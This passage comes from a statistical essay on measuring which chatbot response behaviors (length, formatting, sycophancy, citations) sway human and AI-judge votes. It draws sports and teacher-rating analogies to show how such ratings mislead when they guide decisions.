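These regressions also have no model effects, so the 19 points for formatting are probably too high. The figure for bold text in the French arena was too high for the same reason until Zilinskas and colleagues added model effects.

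Preferences also varied between datasets. Arena voters liked an informal tone, for example, while participants in PRISM disliked it.

### Comparing discovery methods

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared five ways to discover features, using 27,734 pairs from Arena and two other datasets. They wanted to explain the choices of three AI judges and see how these differed from human choices. Each method produced 32 features.

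An autoencoder like the one in Movva and colleagues' study gave 18 features with reliable descriptions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, gave only 4. Two other methods trained a neural network to predict the judges' choices and then looked for features inside it. These features predicted the choices much better. Given one pair in which the judge chose A and one in which it chose B, they ranked the two correctly 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 61% to 66% for the autoencoder. But at most 6 of the 32 had a reliable description, so the features that best explain a vote may be ones that nobody can describe reliably.

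To measure each feature's effect, Wedgwood and colleagues used a length-controlled win rate. They kept only the pairs in which the feature was active and fitted

P(response 1 wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

where D is 1 if response 1 shows more of the feature and 0 if response 2 does, x is the standardized difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function. For each pair, they calculated

σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)

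and averaged the results. If α is −0.2 and β is 0.4, a pair of equally long responses contributes 55% − 45% = 10 points.

The formula holds only length constant, although the paper describes it as holding other features constant. This is like adjusting a basketball player's rating for one teammate and ignoring the other eight players on the court. The measure is still useful for comparing judges, because every judge saw the same pairs. On a feature for fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests, the win-rate change was about six points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than for people. All three AI judges preferred concrete, measurable advice to advice that embraced uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. Behavior ratings fitted to an AI judge's votes can therefore have the wrong sign for human voters.

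### When the labels are wrong

Sharma and colleagues accepted that GPT-4 might have made some labeling errors but didn't consider them a significant problem in such a large dataset. However, more data doesn't remove the bias that labeling errors cause.

Suppose candor has a true rating of 0.4 per standard deviation and length has no effect. Candid responses tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6. A program counts length exactly, but only 60% of the variation in the candor labels reflects real differences. Even with unlimited votes, the regression would rate candor at about 0.20 and length at 0.12. Label noise halves candor's rating, and length gets some of the lost credit because it helps predict which responses are really candid.

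Subtracting one score from another can make the noise worse, because the difference contains the errors in both. When Fradkin and colleagues sorted accuracy scores into low, middle and high, their two AI judges agreed on about 81% of responses. The judges agreed less often, 58% of the time, on which response in a battle was more accurate, partly because that comparison combines the errors in two scores and partly because it used the full scale instead of the three groups.

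Random labeling errors weaken associations, while systematic errors can push them in either direction, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that models make different mistakes, so the bias depends on which model labels the data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that AI labels can produce a statistically significant effect with the wrong sign. The last two studies mostly concern labels used as the outcome of a regression, but mislabeled behaviors used as predictors cause similar problems.

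The choice of labeler can change which behavior best predicts votes. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, labeled 12 qualities of responses to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena. Plausibility best predicted votes when GPT-4o did the labeling, correctness when two other AI models did, and completeness when humans labeled a sample.

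The usual remedy is to have people carefully label a random subset. In the candor example, an analyst could use 1,000 such pairs to estimate that about 60% of the variation in the AI labels is real, give or take 4 percentage points, then correct the regression and recover ratings close to 0.4 for candor and 0 for length. A second AI labeler is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.8, an analyst who took that as the share of real variation would get 0.26 for candor and 0.08 for length.

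Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning are more general methods that combine many AI labels with a smaller human-labeled sample, and free software exists for both. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping the labeler's probabilities as well. If a model assigns a 55% probability that a response hedges, recording 0.55 preserves information that a plain "yes" would lose.

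A discovered feature can also have a misleading name, even when it is measured exactly. In Movva and colleagues' study, the average correlation between a feature's values and the labels based on its description was only 0.33, including features they later dropped. The rating is calculated from the feature's values, so readers who rely on the name may credit the wrong behavior. An analyst can check for this by relabeling pairs from the description alone and fitting the regression again. The researchers did this for 12 behaviors, with 10,000 pairs per dataset.

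### Testing hundreds of behaviors

AI labeling makes it easy to test many behaviors, and some will appear to matter by chance. If an analyst tests 200 behaviors at the 5% significance level and none has a real effect, about ten will still appear significant. Autoencoders can produce far more candidates. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one with features numbered above 60,000.

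The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 behaviors, each one's p-value must be below 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%. This stricter threshold requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rating of 0.1 for a behavior that always differs, the analyst needs about 8,100 even battles, instead of about 3,100 without the correction. Movva and colleagues used this correction for their 22 Arena features, so each p-value had to be below 0.23%.

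The correction assumes that the analyst counts every test, including those left off the published list. An autoencoder trained only on responses doesn't use the votes, so the votes can't bias which behaviors it finds. But Findeis's method uses people's choices to propose principles, and analysts who build a list that way should test it on battles they didn't use to create it.

In very large datasets, tiny or confounded effects are a bigger concern than false discoveries from chance. In the largest dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, 29 of 31 features remained significant after the correction, including at least four that changed the win rate by three points or less. For someone deciding what to change in a response, the size of an effect matters more than whether it is significant.

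### Several names for one behavior

Long lists often contain the same behavior under several names. Suppose compliments have a rating of 0.30 and the list describes them in five ways, such as "praises the question" and "flatters the user". If all five labels apply to exactly the same responses, a joint ridge regression gives each about 0.06, and a reader looking for large ratings could miss them all. Running a separate regression for each label would give each the full 0.30.

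Discovery methods produce duplicates too. On one dataset, quadrupling the autoencoder's features from 32 to 128 only tripled the number that were distinct and reliable, from 24 to 72.

Noisy labels can make duplicate behaviors hard to detect with the usual checks. If two behaviors have a true correlation of 0.9 but only 60% of the variation in each label is real, the labels correlate at only 0.54. The variance inflation factor falls from 5.3 to 1.4, a level most analysts would consider safe. The correlation of −0.3 between Sharma and colleagues' two agreement estimates may therefore understate how closely the behaviors were related, and merging them was sensible.

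Averaging duplicates solves the problem and can also reduce label noise. Suppose five labels measure the same behavior with independent errors, and 60% of the variation in each label reflects real differences in that behavior. For the average of the five, that share is 88%. In the candor example, using the average raises candor's rating from 0.20 to 0.33 and lowers length's rating from 0.12 to 0.04. Asking the same model five questions will help less, because it may make the same mistake about a response each time.

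### Behaviors missing from the list

A behavior that isn't on the list can't receive a rating, so its effect shows up in the ratings of listed behaviors that tend to occur with it. Suppose compliments have no effect on votes, but agreeing with the user's opinion has a rating of 0.5. Suppose also that when only one of the two responses contains a compliment, that response shows 0.4 units more agreement on average. If agreement is missing from the list, compliments get a rating of about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

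Leaving a player out of a plus-minus regression has a similar effect, but basketball's fixed team size partly guards against it. In the two-a-side game described earlier, Ana is worth five points more than each of the other four players. If the analyst deletes her column, the regression rates the others at −5 each and still predicts every margin. Each side always has two players, so the remaining columns show which side Ana was on, if she played, and the other players' ratings are measured relative to hers.

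Deleting Ben's column as well distorts the ratings. Cal, Dee and Eli then get −2.5 each, while Ana and Ben are both fixed at zero. Ben appears to be 2.5 points better than three players who are just as good as he is, because the regression no longer separates him from Ana. Responses have no fixed number of behaviors, so leaving out even one can distort the ratings in this way.

The most important omission in the discovery studies is correctness, since both removed prompts with objectively correct answers. Their ratings therefore apply mainly to requests for advice, opinions and creative writing. Even for these requests, a behavior's rating can reflect the effect of something else. In Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices among AI responses, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability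 was usually irrelevant to the request, as when someone wanted help building a first website. The list of behaviors didn't include bringing up an irrelevant topic, so that effect was counted against sustainability.

Comparing a list's predictions with those of a model that reads the full text can reveal that the list is missing something. On the Arena data, the discovered features achieved 93% of a trained preference model's improvement over guessing. On the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had also used, they achieved only 30%, so the list for that dataset leaves out a lot of what people responded to. A high percentage doesn't prove that a list is complete, because behaviors that often occur alongside a missing one can predict votes almost as well as the missing behavior itself.

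Sharma and colleagues' test, which removes one behavior at a time, shows how much the other ratings change when a behavior is missing from the list. It is a helpful guide if the unlisted behaviors resemble the listed ones, but it can understate the problem if an unlisted behavior has a larger effect or is more strongly correlated with a listed one. An analyst can also have a model read the battles that the regression predicted worst and suggest what the winning responses had in common. Any behavior found this way needs testing on new battles.

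## Experiments that change one behavior at a time

An unlisted behavior distorts a regression when it tends to occur with the listed behaviors. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one behavior in a finished response, leaving the rest alone and collecting votes on the result. Researchers can show voters the two versions side by side, or flip a coin to decide which version to compare with another model's response. In both designs, whether the behavior is present is unrelated to the response's facts, its author or the prompt, so researchers don't have to measure them.

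No number of ordinary votes can show whether a rating of 0.2 for headings reflects a causal effect. But if researchers added headings to finished responses and showed both versions to voters, about 785 decisive votes would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size.

### What random assignment leaves unsolved

Few edits change only one thing. Adding headings to an essay usually means regrouping its paragraphs and adding a few words. Random assignment lets a researcher attribute the difference in votes to the whole edit, but not to the headings alone. The extra words count as part of the behavior if the researcher wants the total effect of adding headings, and as a side effect if they want only the direct effect.

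The result also depends on the prompts. An effect measured on used-car questions is weak evidence about the effect on condolence letters, but an experiment can include both kinds of prompt and estimate the effect separately for each.

A behavior looks stronger when voters compare a response with its own edited copy than when they compare two different responses. If a table adds 0.30 to the log-odds of winning, a response with the table beats an otherwise identical one 57.4% of the time. In an ordinary battle the responses also differ in quality, and if those differences have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the response with the table wins only 54.5% of the time on average. A regression that doesn't control for quality would then give tables a rating of 0.18. Readers value the table equally in both cases, so a larger estimate from an experiment doesn't prove that the regression was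 wrong.

### Experiments with human voters

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. These were six kinds of answer, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. One kind was correct and well written, and the other five had factual or language mistakes. The researchers checked the answers by hand and corrected those that didn't fit their type. They then paired each answer with every other answer to the same question, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. A total of 377 crowd workers judged the full set, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged 200 comparisons.

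The study reports ratings on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. These ratings imply how often the correct 100-word answer should beat each alternative, counting a tie as half a win.

| Alternative answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 50 words | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% |
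| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% |
| Grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% |

Crowd workers penalized answers more for being short than for having major errors. Their ratings imply that a 100-word answer with about three major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time, while experts would choose the correct one 69% of the time. In all six kinds of answer, crowd workers rated the longer version 72 to 121 points higher, and the average gap corresponds to a 63% win rate for the longer version.

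The figures for errors are less reliable. GPT-4 wrote each type of answer separately instead of editing one original, so the answers differ in more than their mistakes. For a question about dealing with stress, the correct answer recommends exercise and sleep, while the one with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and an invented combination of flute playing and yoga. The expert ratings are based on only about 33 comparisons per type, and crowd workers and experts agreed on individual comparisons barely more often than by chance.

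*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing one behavior at a time. GPT-4o rewrote responses to increase length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness while preserving other features. People compared 100 pairs for each behavior, and the majority of three votes decided the winner of each pair.

People chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time. Across the five behaviors, the amount of a behavior correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average), so people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions overall.

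With 100 pairs, however, the study could reliably detect only effects that moved the win rate to about 64% or beyond. Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing a version, the majority of three will choose it 57.5% of the time, so these rates aren't directly comparable with arena win rates, which are based on single votes.

The measured effect of length depends on how researchers make answers longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues padded concise answers with redundant phrases, whereas Wu and Aji asked for longer answers, which have room for more advice. A preference for Wu and Aji's longer answers wouldn't show that readers like padding.

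### Edits judged by AI

AI judges can compare thousands of edited pairs cheaply, so experiments with them are more common than experiments with human judges. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made 200 pairs of original and edited responses for each format by removing that format from responses to Arena prompts. They also counted how often each format appeared in the preferred and rejected responses of existing datasets.

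Those counts allow a comparison of GPT-4's choices on edited and unedited responses. The first two columns below are rough win rates calculated from the counts, assuming that one response's format is unrelated to the other's. They don't adjust for which models wrote the responses.

| Format | People, unedited Arena responses | GPT-4, unedited responses | GPT-4, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 63% | 79% | 90% |
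| List | 58% | 62% | 76% |
| Emoji | 54% | 59% | 87% |
| Exclamation mark | 55% | 52% | 81% |
| Link | 53% | 55% | 87% |
| Affirmative tone | 53% | 53% | 89% |

Every format helps in all three columns, but GPT-4's preferences look far stronger in the edited pairs, where the win rate for an affirmative tone rises from 53% to 89%. Part of the gap may come from different prompts, GPT-4 versions and confounders. Even a slight preference can also decide nearly every comparison when two responses are otherwise identical, so the 89% doesn't mean that tone usually outweighs content.

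These experiments measure how AI judges choose between responses, and the judges often disagree with one another and with people. The version with emoji won 97% of the time with one preference model tested by Zhang and colleagues and 15% with another. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Experiments with AI judges are useful for finding out what a judge rewards before training a model on its scores, but they can't replace human votes.

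If a model edits only one response in a pair and then judges both, it could prefer the edited response partly because of its own writing style, not just the behavior being tested. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels some side effects of editing by rewriting a response to change the behavior, then rewriting the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original.

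One test measured whether starting a movie review with a vowel affects its score from a reward model, a program that scores responses during AI training. It presumably doesn't. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. A review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the opening "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

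As the researchers increased the number of typos, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave a much larger effect of length than the double-rewrite method did. Some of the apparent effect of length therefore came from other differences between long and short responses.

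Side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the behavior. Typo fixes can meet the first condition because GPT-4o makes them whichever way it changes the opening. Changes to headings may not meet it, because adding headings makes a response longer and removing them makes it shorter, so the difference in length remains in the comparison.

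Reber and colleagues also distinguish between the effect of removing a behavior from responses that have it and the effect of adding it to responses that don't, which can differ substantially. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of removal. Removing tables from car comparisons, where a model chose to use them, could lose the model many votes, even if adding tables to condolence letters would lose votes too.

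### Randomizing the parts of an agent

Arena has used randomization on a large scale since June 2026, but for the parts of AI agents instead of behaviors. In its Agent Arena, a session can in principle receive a randomly chosen main model, set of tools and system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The estimated effect of option t for part k is

τ̂ = Σ(sessions with t) wᵢYᵢ / Σ(sessions with t) wᵢ − Σ(all sessions) wᵢYᵢ / Σ(all sessions) wᵢ

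wᵢ = Πₖ qₖ(Tᵢₖ) / pᵢₖ(Tᵢₖ)

Here Yᵢ is the outcome of session i, and Tᵢₖ is the option the session received for part k. Arena assigned that option with probability p, and q is the option's probability in a baseline where all options are usually equally likely. The weights w correct for Arena assigning some options more often than others.

Suppose Arena assigns model M to 75% of sessions and model N to 25%, and that M succeeds in 60% of its sessions and N in 50%. Weighting M's sessions by 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 and N's by 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 gives the models equal influence on the average. The weighted average is 55%, so M's effect is +5 points and N's is −5. Without the weights, the average would be 57.5% and the effects would be +2.5 and −7.5.

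Arena's method draws each part independently, so a good model won't systematically appear with good tools. This separates the parts by design, whereas a plus-minus analyst can separate teammates only if substitutions happen to split them up. So far, only the main model varies, so the product in the weights has a single factor and the method has not yet divided credit among parts.

Instead of votes, Arena records five signals from each session:

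- whether the user marks the task a success
- whether praise outnumbers complaints
- whether the agent carries out corrections
- how quickly it recovers from failed commands
- whether it calls tools that don't exist

Arena estimates effects for each signal and averages them. This list describes the June version. Arena revised the signals and their definitions on November 18, 2026.

Random assignment may not fully protect two of these signals from bias. Users correct an agent only when it goes wrong, and a better model may go wrong mainly on harder tasks. If Arena compares success rates only in sessions with a correction, it may be comparing the models on tasks of different difficulty, even though it assigned the models at random.

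A behavior is harder to randomize than a model because the platform has to instruct the model or edit its response, and an instruction rarely works every time. Suppose telling a model to use tables raises the share of responses with tables from 20% to 80% and the win rate by 3 points. If the instruction affects votes only through tables, the win rate of the responses that gained a table rose by an average of 3 / 0.6 = 5 points.

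That condition is hard to meet. When Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or detailed, Mixtral's length-adjusted win rate barely differed between the two instructions (23.0% and 23.2%), but Claude 2.1's rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. The request for detail may have changed the content of Claude's answers as well as their length, or the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of length.

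### Do experiments and regressions agree?

The most direct comparison between ratings and an experiment used AI models as voters and items much simpler than chatbot responses. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They used a regression to estimate how features such as size, popularity or a starting vowel affected the choices. They then built pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others.

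The regression's predictions correlated with the win rates in the matched pairs at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, which is good evidence that a joint regression can recover real preferences. But the average error was 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names. Both are larger than the effect of a behavior rating of 0.1, which changes the win rate in an even battle by only 2.5 points.

Multiples of ten show why the adjustment matters. They won between 37% and 52% of the original choices, depending on the model, but 81% to 85% of the matched pairs. The models tended to choose primes, and multiples of ten are never prime, which may have lowered their win rate in the original choices. Even the matched pairs can't completely isolate the feature, because every multiple of ten is also a multiple of two and five.

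Numbers are an easy case because their features are exact and there is little else to like or dislike about them. Responses have many qualities that no analyst has measured, and the available comparisons for people's choices among responses are much rougher.

| Behavior | Ordinary choices | Experiment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One standard deviation longer wins 56% (Arena's style control) | 100 words beat 50 words 63% of the time (Wu and Aji, crowd workers) | Same sign, no common unit |
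| Factual accuracy | A perfect score beats 3 out of 10 in 79% of cases (Fradkin and colleagues) | No errors beat about three major ones in 59% of cases for crowd workers and 83% for experts (Wu and Aji) | Same sign, size depends on the voters |
| Lists | The response with a list wins 65.5% (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Substantially higher correlation with choices (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Same sign, larger in the experiment |
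| Jargon | The response with jargon wins 54.4% (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Lower correlation with choices (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Less favorable in the experiment |
| Agreement with the user | Raises the win rate by at most about 6 points (Sharma and colleagues) | About 50% (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Too few pairs to tell |

The results for lists and jargon come from the same study, which compared its edited pairs with 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed lists more when little else differed. The difference for jargon went in the opposite direction. One explanation is that jargon in unedited responses often accompanies real expertise and gets some of the credit for it. Randomization prevents this kind of mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the paper treats the training data as human choices, but some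 datasets in the collection contain synthetic pairs.

The correlations of vagueness, length and sycophancy with human choices were about the same in both kinds of data. This is mildly reassuring, but these are simple correlations without model effects, so they don't test a behavior rating from a joint regression.

### A trial for arena ratings

The missing comparison is between ratings from ordinary arena votes and ratings from votes on responses whose behaviors were randomized, with the same kinds of users and prompts in both. An arena could run it within its normal battles. To test headings, bold text, opening compliments and closing summaries, for example, a program would make a separate random choice about whether to include each behavior in each response, and an AI editor would produce the required version. The editor would rewrite every response, including those that already fit, so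 that its own style appeared on both sides of each battle.

Political scientists and market researchers use a similar design, the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes what these experiments usually estimate, the average marginal component effect. This is the change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. The average depends on how common the others are, so the arena should also report results separately for responses with and without each of the other three behaviors.

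Each behavior would differ in half of the battles and be uncorrelated with the other three, so the same votes could test all four. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 6,300 decisive votes in even battles, or about 9,200 if half the battles had a 90% favorite. With 31% ties, as in the Chatbot Arena data, collecting 9,200 decisive votes would take about 13,400 battles.

The same number would be enough to detect an error of 0.1 in a rating, as long as the rating came from enough ordinary votes to have little random error. If headings had a rating of 0.2 but an effect of 0.1 in the trial, about half of their credit would belong to something else. Using battles between different models, instead of pairs of edited copies, keeps the rating and the trial effect on a similar scale.

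The arena should analyze each response by the version it was assigned, even when the editor failed to follow the instruction. Discarding failures could undo the randomization, because some responses are harder to edit than others. A small extra set of battles between original responses and rewrites meant to change nothing would show how much the editor alone affects votes.

The effect of citations could be tested in a smaller trial. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, researchers comparing scientific answers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. A trial could delete repeated citations without changing the rest of the text. If the true effect is that large, about 1,600 decisive votes on pairs that differ by one standard deviation in citation count would be enough to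 detect it.

Comparing effects between kinds of prompts takes more battles. The four-behavior trial would need about 54,000 battles, half with coding prompts and half with other prompts, to detect a difference of 0.1 in the effect of headings between the two groups.

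## What went wrong when such ratings guided decisions

Clubs, schools and AI companies have often acted on ratings or votes without running experiments. Such decisions can go wrong even when the regression is sound. People may treat a noisy rating as precise, or use it in a setting where it no longer holds. They may also turn a rating into a target, which gives others a reason to raise it without improving what it is meant to measure.

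Few failures are well documented. Clubs keep most of their analysis private, and a bad signing can have many causes. In AI, the best-known failures involve votes, or model scores based on votes, rather than ratings of single behaviors. The table also includes two sports cases where the risk is clear but nobody has shown that harm followed.

| Decision | Error or risk | What guided it |
|---|---|---|
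| Dallas signs Evan Eschmeyer (2001) | Noise | Plus-minus data |
| An optimization model picks soccer transfers (2019, simulated) | Noise, new setting | Regularized plus-minus |
| Hockey contracts pay bonuses for plus-minus | Noise, target | Raw plus-minus |
| Houston uses test-score ratings to judge teachers (until 2017) | Noise | A regression similar to plus-minus |
| Meta publicizes the score of a Llama 4 version tuned to please voters (2025) | Target, new setting | Arena votes |
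| Developers test many private versions and publish the best (2025) | Noise, target | Arena scores |
| OpenAI adds user feedback to GPT-4o's training (2025) | Target | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |

### Basketball contracts and lineups

In the summer of 2001, the Dallas Mavericks signed Evan Eschmeyer, a backup who had played fewer than 2,000 NBA minutes, for six years and $20 million. According to Cleaning the Glass' *2017-18 Questions*, he played fewer than 500 minutes for Dallas and none in the last three seasons of the contract. The team's owner, Mark Cuban, later blamed the signing on plus-minus data from too small a sample.

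Two thousand minutes is about 4,000 possessions. Sill's one-season penalty would cut a rating based on that many possessions by a third, even if an analyst already knew how good everyone else on the court was. The penalty, which Sill did not propose until 2010, would have made Eschmeyer look less impressive, though not necessarily ordinary.

Cleaning the Glass also describes a success. During the 2005–06 season, the Houston Rockets called up Chuck Hayes, an undersized big man with a broken jump shot, from the minor league. Houston's defense was elite in the roughly 500 minutes he played. The team gave him almost 1,700 minutes the next season, saw the same result and re-signed him to a small three-year deal. Houston started with less data than Dallas had on Eschmeyer, but it collected more before committing. The two cases are memorable because of how they turned out, so they don't show how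 often such signings work.

Winval, an early adjusted plus-minus system that Wayne Winston and Jeff Sagarin developed with Cuban's support, gave Dallas ratings that other teams lacked. In April 2004, The Washington Times (2004) reported that Winval's highest-rated Washington player was Butler, a reserve who averaged 3.4 points in 13.5 minutes a game. By Winval's estimate, the team played 14.2 points per 48 minutes better with him than it would with an average player. That is about 16 points per 100 possessions, or five standard deviations above average on the spread that Sill's penalty implies. A team that took the estimate literally would have paid a reserve a superstar's salary.

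Cuban described a more cautious use in January 2005 on his blog, Blog Maverick (2005). Dallas gave more weight to baskets in close games than in routs, and combined players' ratings to find lineups that did well against particular opposing lineups. Assistant coaches reviewed the results before games. Cuban thought the results could be worth a couple of possessions in a playoff game, but he called them worthless on their own because they left out what coaches know, such as when a player tires or who struggles against a zone defense. The ratings he posted also changed quickly. LeBron James had an index of 11.9 for the season so far but 1.2 for his last three games.

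Cuban found the ratings most useful in the playoffs, after Dallas had played its opponent four times. Four games still provide very little data about a matchup. A lineup that plays 12 minutes in each has played 48 minutes in total, the length of one game, and the margin of a single game typically differs from its expected value by about 12 points. Nobody can tell whether the lineup data helped, because Dallas couldn't replay its games with different lineups.

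More data reduces noise but doesn't guarantee that a rating will hold on a new team. Cleaning the Glass' *2017-18 Answers* discusses Ricky Rubio, Jae Crowder, Amir Johnson and Patrick Patterson, who all changed teams in 2017 and whose plus-minus was much better than their reputations. Four players are too few to show how well ratings transfer in general. The site's rule of thumb is to trust a rating more when it comes from several teams and roles, but a front office has to decide before a player's career is over.

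A player's rating can also change while he stays on the same team. The Ringer (2024) examined why Luka Doncic, one of the league's best scorers, had so little apparent effect on Dallas's results. His on/off rating (the team's net points per 100 possessions with him on the court minus the same figure without him) was only +0.2 in 2021–22. In the 2023–24 season, it was −1.2 through late January but +9.4 by the end.

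Steve Ilardi, a pioneer of adjusted plus-minus, thought Doncic's low on/off ratings in earlier seasons rested on too much data to be a fluke. Coaches and executives told The Ringer that Doncic had started to defend harder and trust his teammates more, and Dallas had added two frontcourt players who suited him. On/off ratings also depend on who plays while a star rests, and Dallas had other strong scorers for those minutes. A club that treated Doncic's low rating as fixed would have missed all of this. No decision followed from the rating, and on/off is a raw comparison, not a regression coefficient. But adjusted ratings also average over a player's roles and effort.

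Despite these problems, NBA teams kept investing in the method. Hvattum reports in *Offensive and Defensive Plus–Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2020) that people who created such ratings work for NBA teams and influence trades and signings. Jeremias Engelmann, who developed ESPN's Real Plus-Minus, writes on Royce Webb's website that Washington hired Sill and that Rosenbaum worked for three teams. According to Diggin Basketball's *Analytics Guides*, Dallas hired Roland Beech, founder of 82games, as a consultant in the 2005–06 season, and by 2010 he sat behind the bench during games as a "stats coach".

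The ratings now include more information. Engelmann recommends using two to three seasons of data, with the latest weighted most, because this version predicts best. Real Plus-Minus and several newer metrics combine RAPM with individual statistics and physical traits, an approach that goes back to Rosenbaum. For a little-used player, they start from how players with similar statistics have performed instead of assuming that the player is average. This reduces noise, but a club still has to judge whether the player will fit its team.

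### Soccer transfers and hockey bonuses

Plus-minus ratings have had less influence in soccer, according to Hvattum. The most detailed proposal for using them comes from Pantuso and Hvattum (2019), in *Maximizing performance with an eye on the finances*. Their optimization model chooses which players a club should buy, sell or loan. It selects a 25-man squad with the highest possible total of plus-minus ratings while staying within the budget and filling every position. It also requires that

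P(squad's market value next season ≥ V) ≥ α

where V is the value the club wants to keep or reach, and α is how sure it wants to be. A club that cares more about its finances sets a higher α. When the researchers aimed for 20% growth in the value of Chelsea's squad and raised α from 0.2 to 0.8, the average age of the players bought fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

The model was a simulation based on the 20 English Premier League clubs in the summer of 2014. Its squads had higher total ratings than those from an older model that maximized market value, but this was nearly inevitable because the new model maximizes ratings. The researchers didn't test whether its recommended signings went on to play well. They also didn't test their market value forecasts on new data, as they acknowledge.

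Small errors could change the ranking, because the ten highest-rated players in the world were within 0.05 goals per match of one another. The Manchester City defender Gaël Clichy ranked second, ahead of Lionel Messi. An optimizer that searches for high ratings tends to find players whose ratings are too high. If 100 equally good players had unpenalized ratings with a standard error of 0.1 goals per match, the highest would be about 0.25 too high on average. A well-chosen penalty counters this, but the one here pulls each player's rating toward 85% of the average rating of his most common teammates. A club that buys a defender from a great team therefore pays for a rating that partly reflects teammates it isn't buying.

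A stricter test would check whether the earlier ratings of players who actually changed clubs in 2014 predicted their new teams' results. This would reflect the effects of both noise and the change of setting.

Hockey clubs have even paid players for plus-minus. FlamesNation's *CBA School* explains that, under an earlier labor agreement, clubs could offer players on entry-level contracts a bonus of up to $212,500 for finishing among their team's top three forwards or top three defensemen in raw plus-minus. Players had to appear in at least 42 games, which excluded the smallest samples but didn't adjust for teammates.

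The bonus also gave players a reason to protect their plus-minus. A forward could do this by staying off the ice when his team was losing late in a game and had replaced its goaltender with an extra attacker, since a goal into the empty net would count against him. But coaches control ice time, and there is no good evidence that players avoided the ice this way.

### Ratings of individual teachers

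Schools provide better evidence on mistakes about individuals. A teacher's value-added score comes from a regression that predicts students' test results from their earlier results. The teacher is credited with the difference between the actual and predicted results, usually shrunk toward the average. Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains*, calculated that with three years of data, such scores would wrongly single out about a quarter of truly average teachers and miss about a quarter of those who differed from average by roughly three months of student learning in math. With one year of data, both error rates rose to about 35%. Suppose 20 of 100 teachers are really that far below average and the other 80 are average. With error rates of 25%, the scores flag 15 of the weak teachers and 20 of the average ones,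 so more than half of the flagged teachers are average.

The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that teachers' value-added scores typically measure correlation, not causation, and that ranking teachers by them can have unintended consequences. It also noted that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim that the district's use of value-added scores violated due process, because teachers had no meaningful way to check the results of a vendor's secret software. Correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the regression for the whole district, which could change everyone else's. Plus-minus ratings also depend on one another, so correcting one can change the others. The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use, and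 the two sides later settled.

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) defends the scores with evidence from teachers who moved between schools or grades. Students' results changed by about as much as the teachers' earlier scores predicted, and students of high-scoring teachers later went to college more often and earned more. The economist Jesse Rothstein disputed whether those moves were a fair test, but soccer and arena ratings lack this kind of evidence from new settings. The findings are compatible with the high error rates, because scores can be right on average and still be wrong about many individual teachers.

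### A model tuned to please voters

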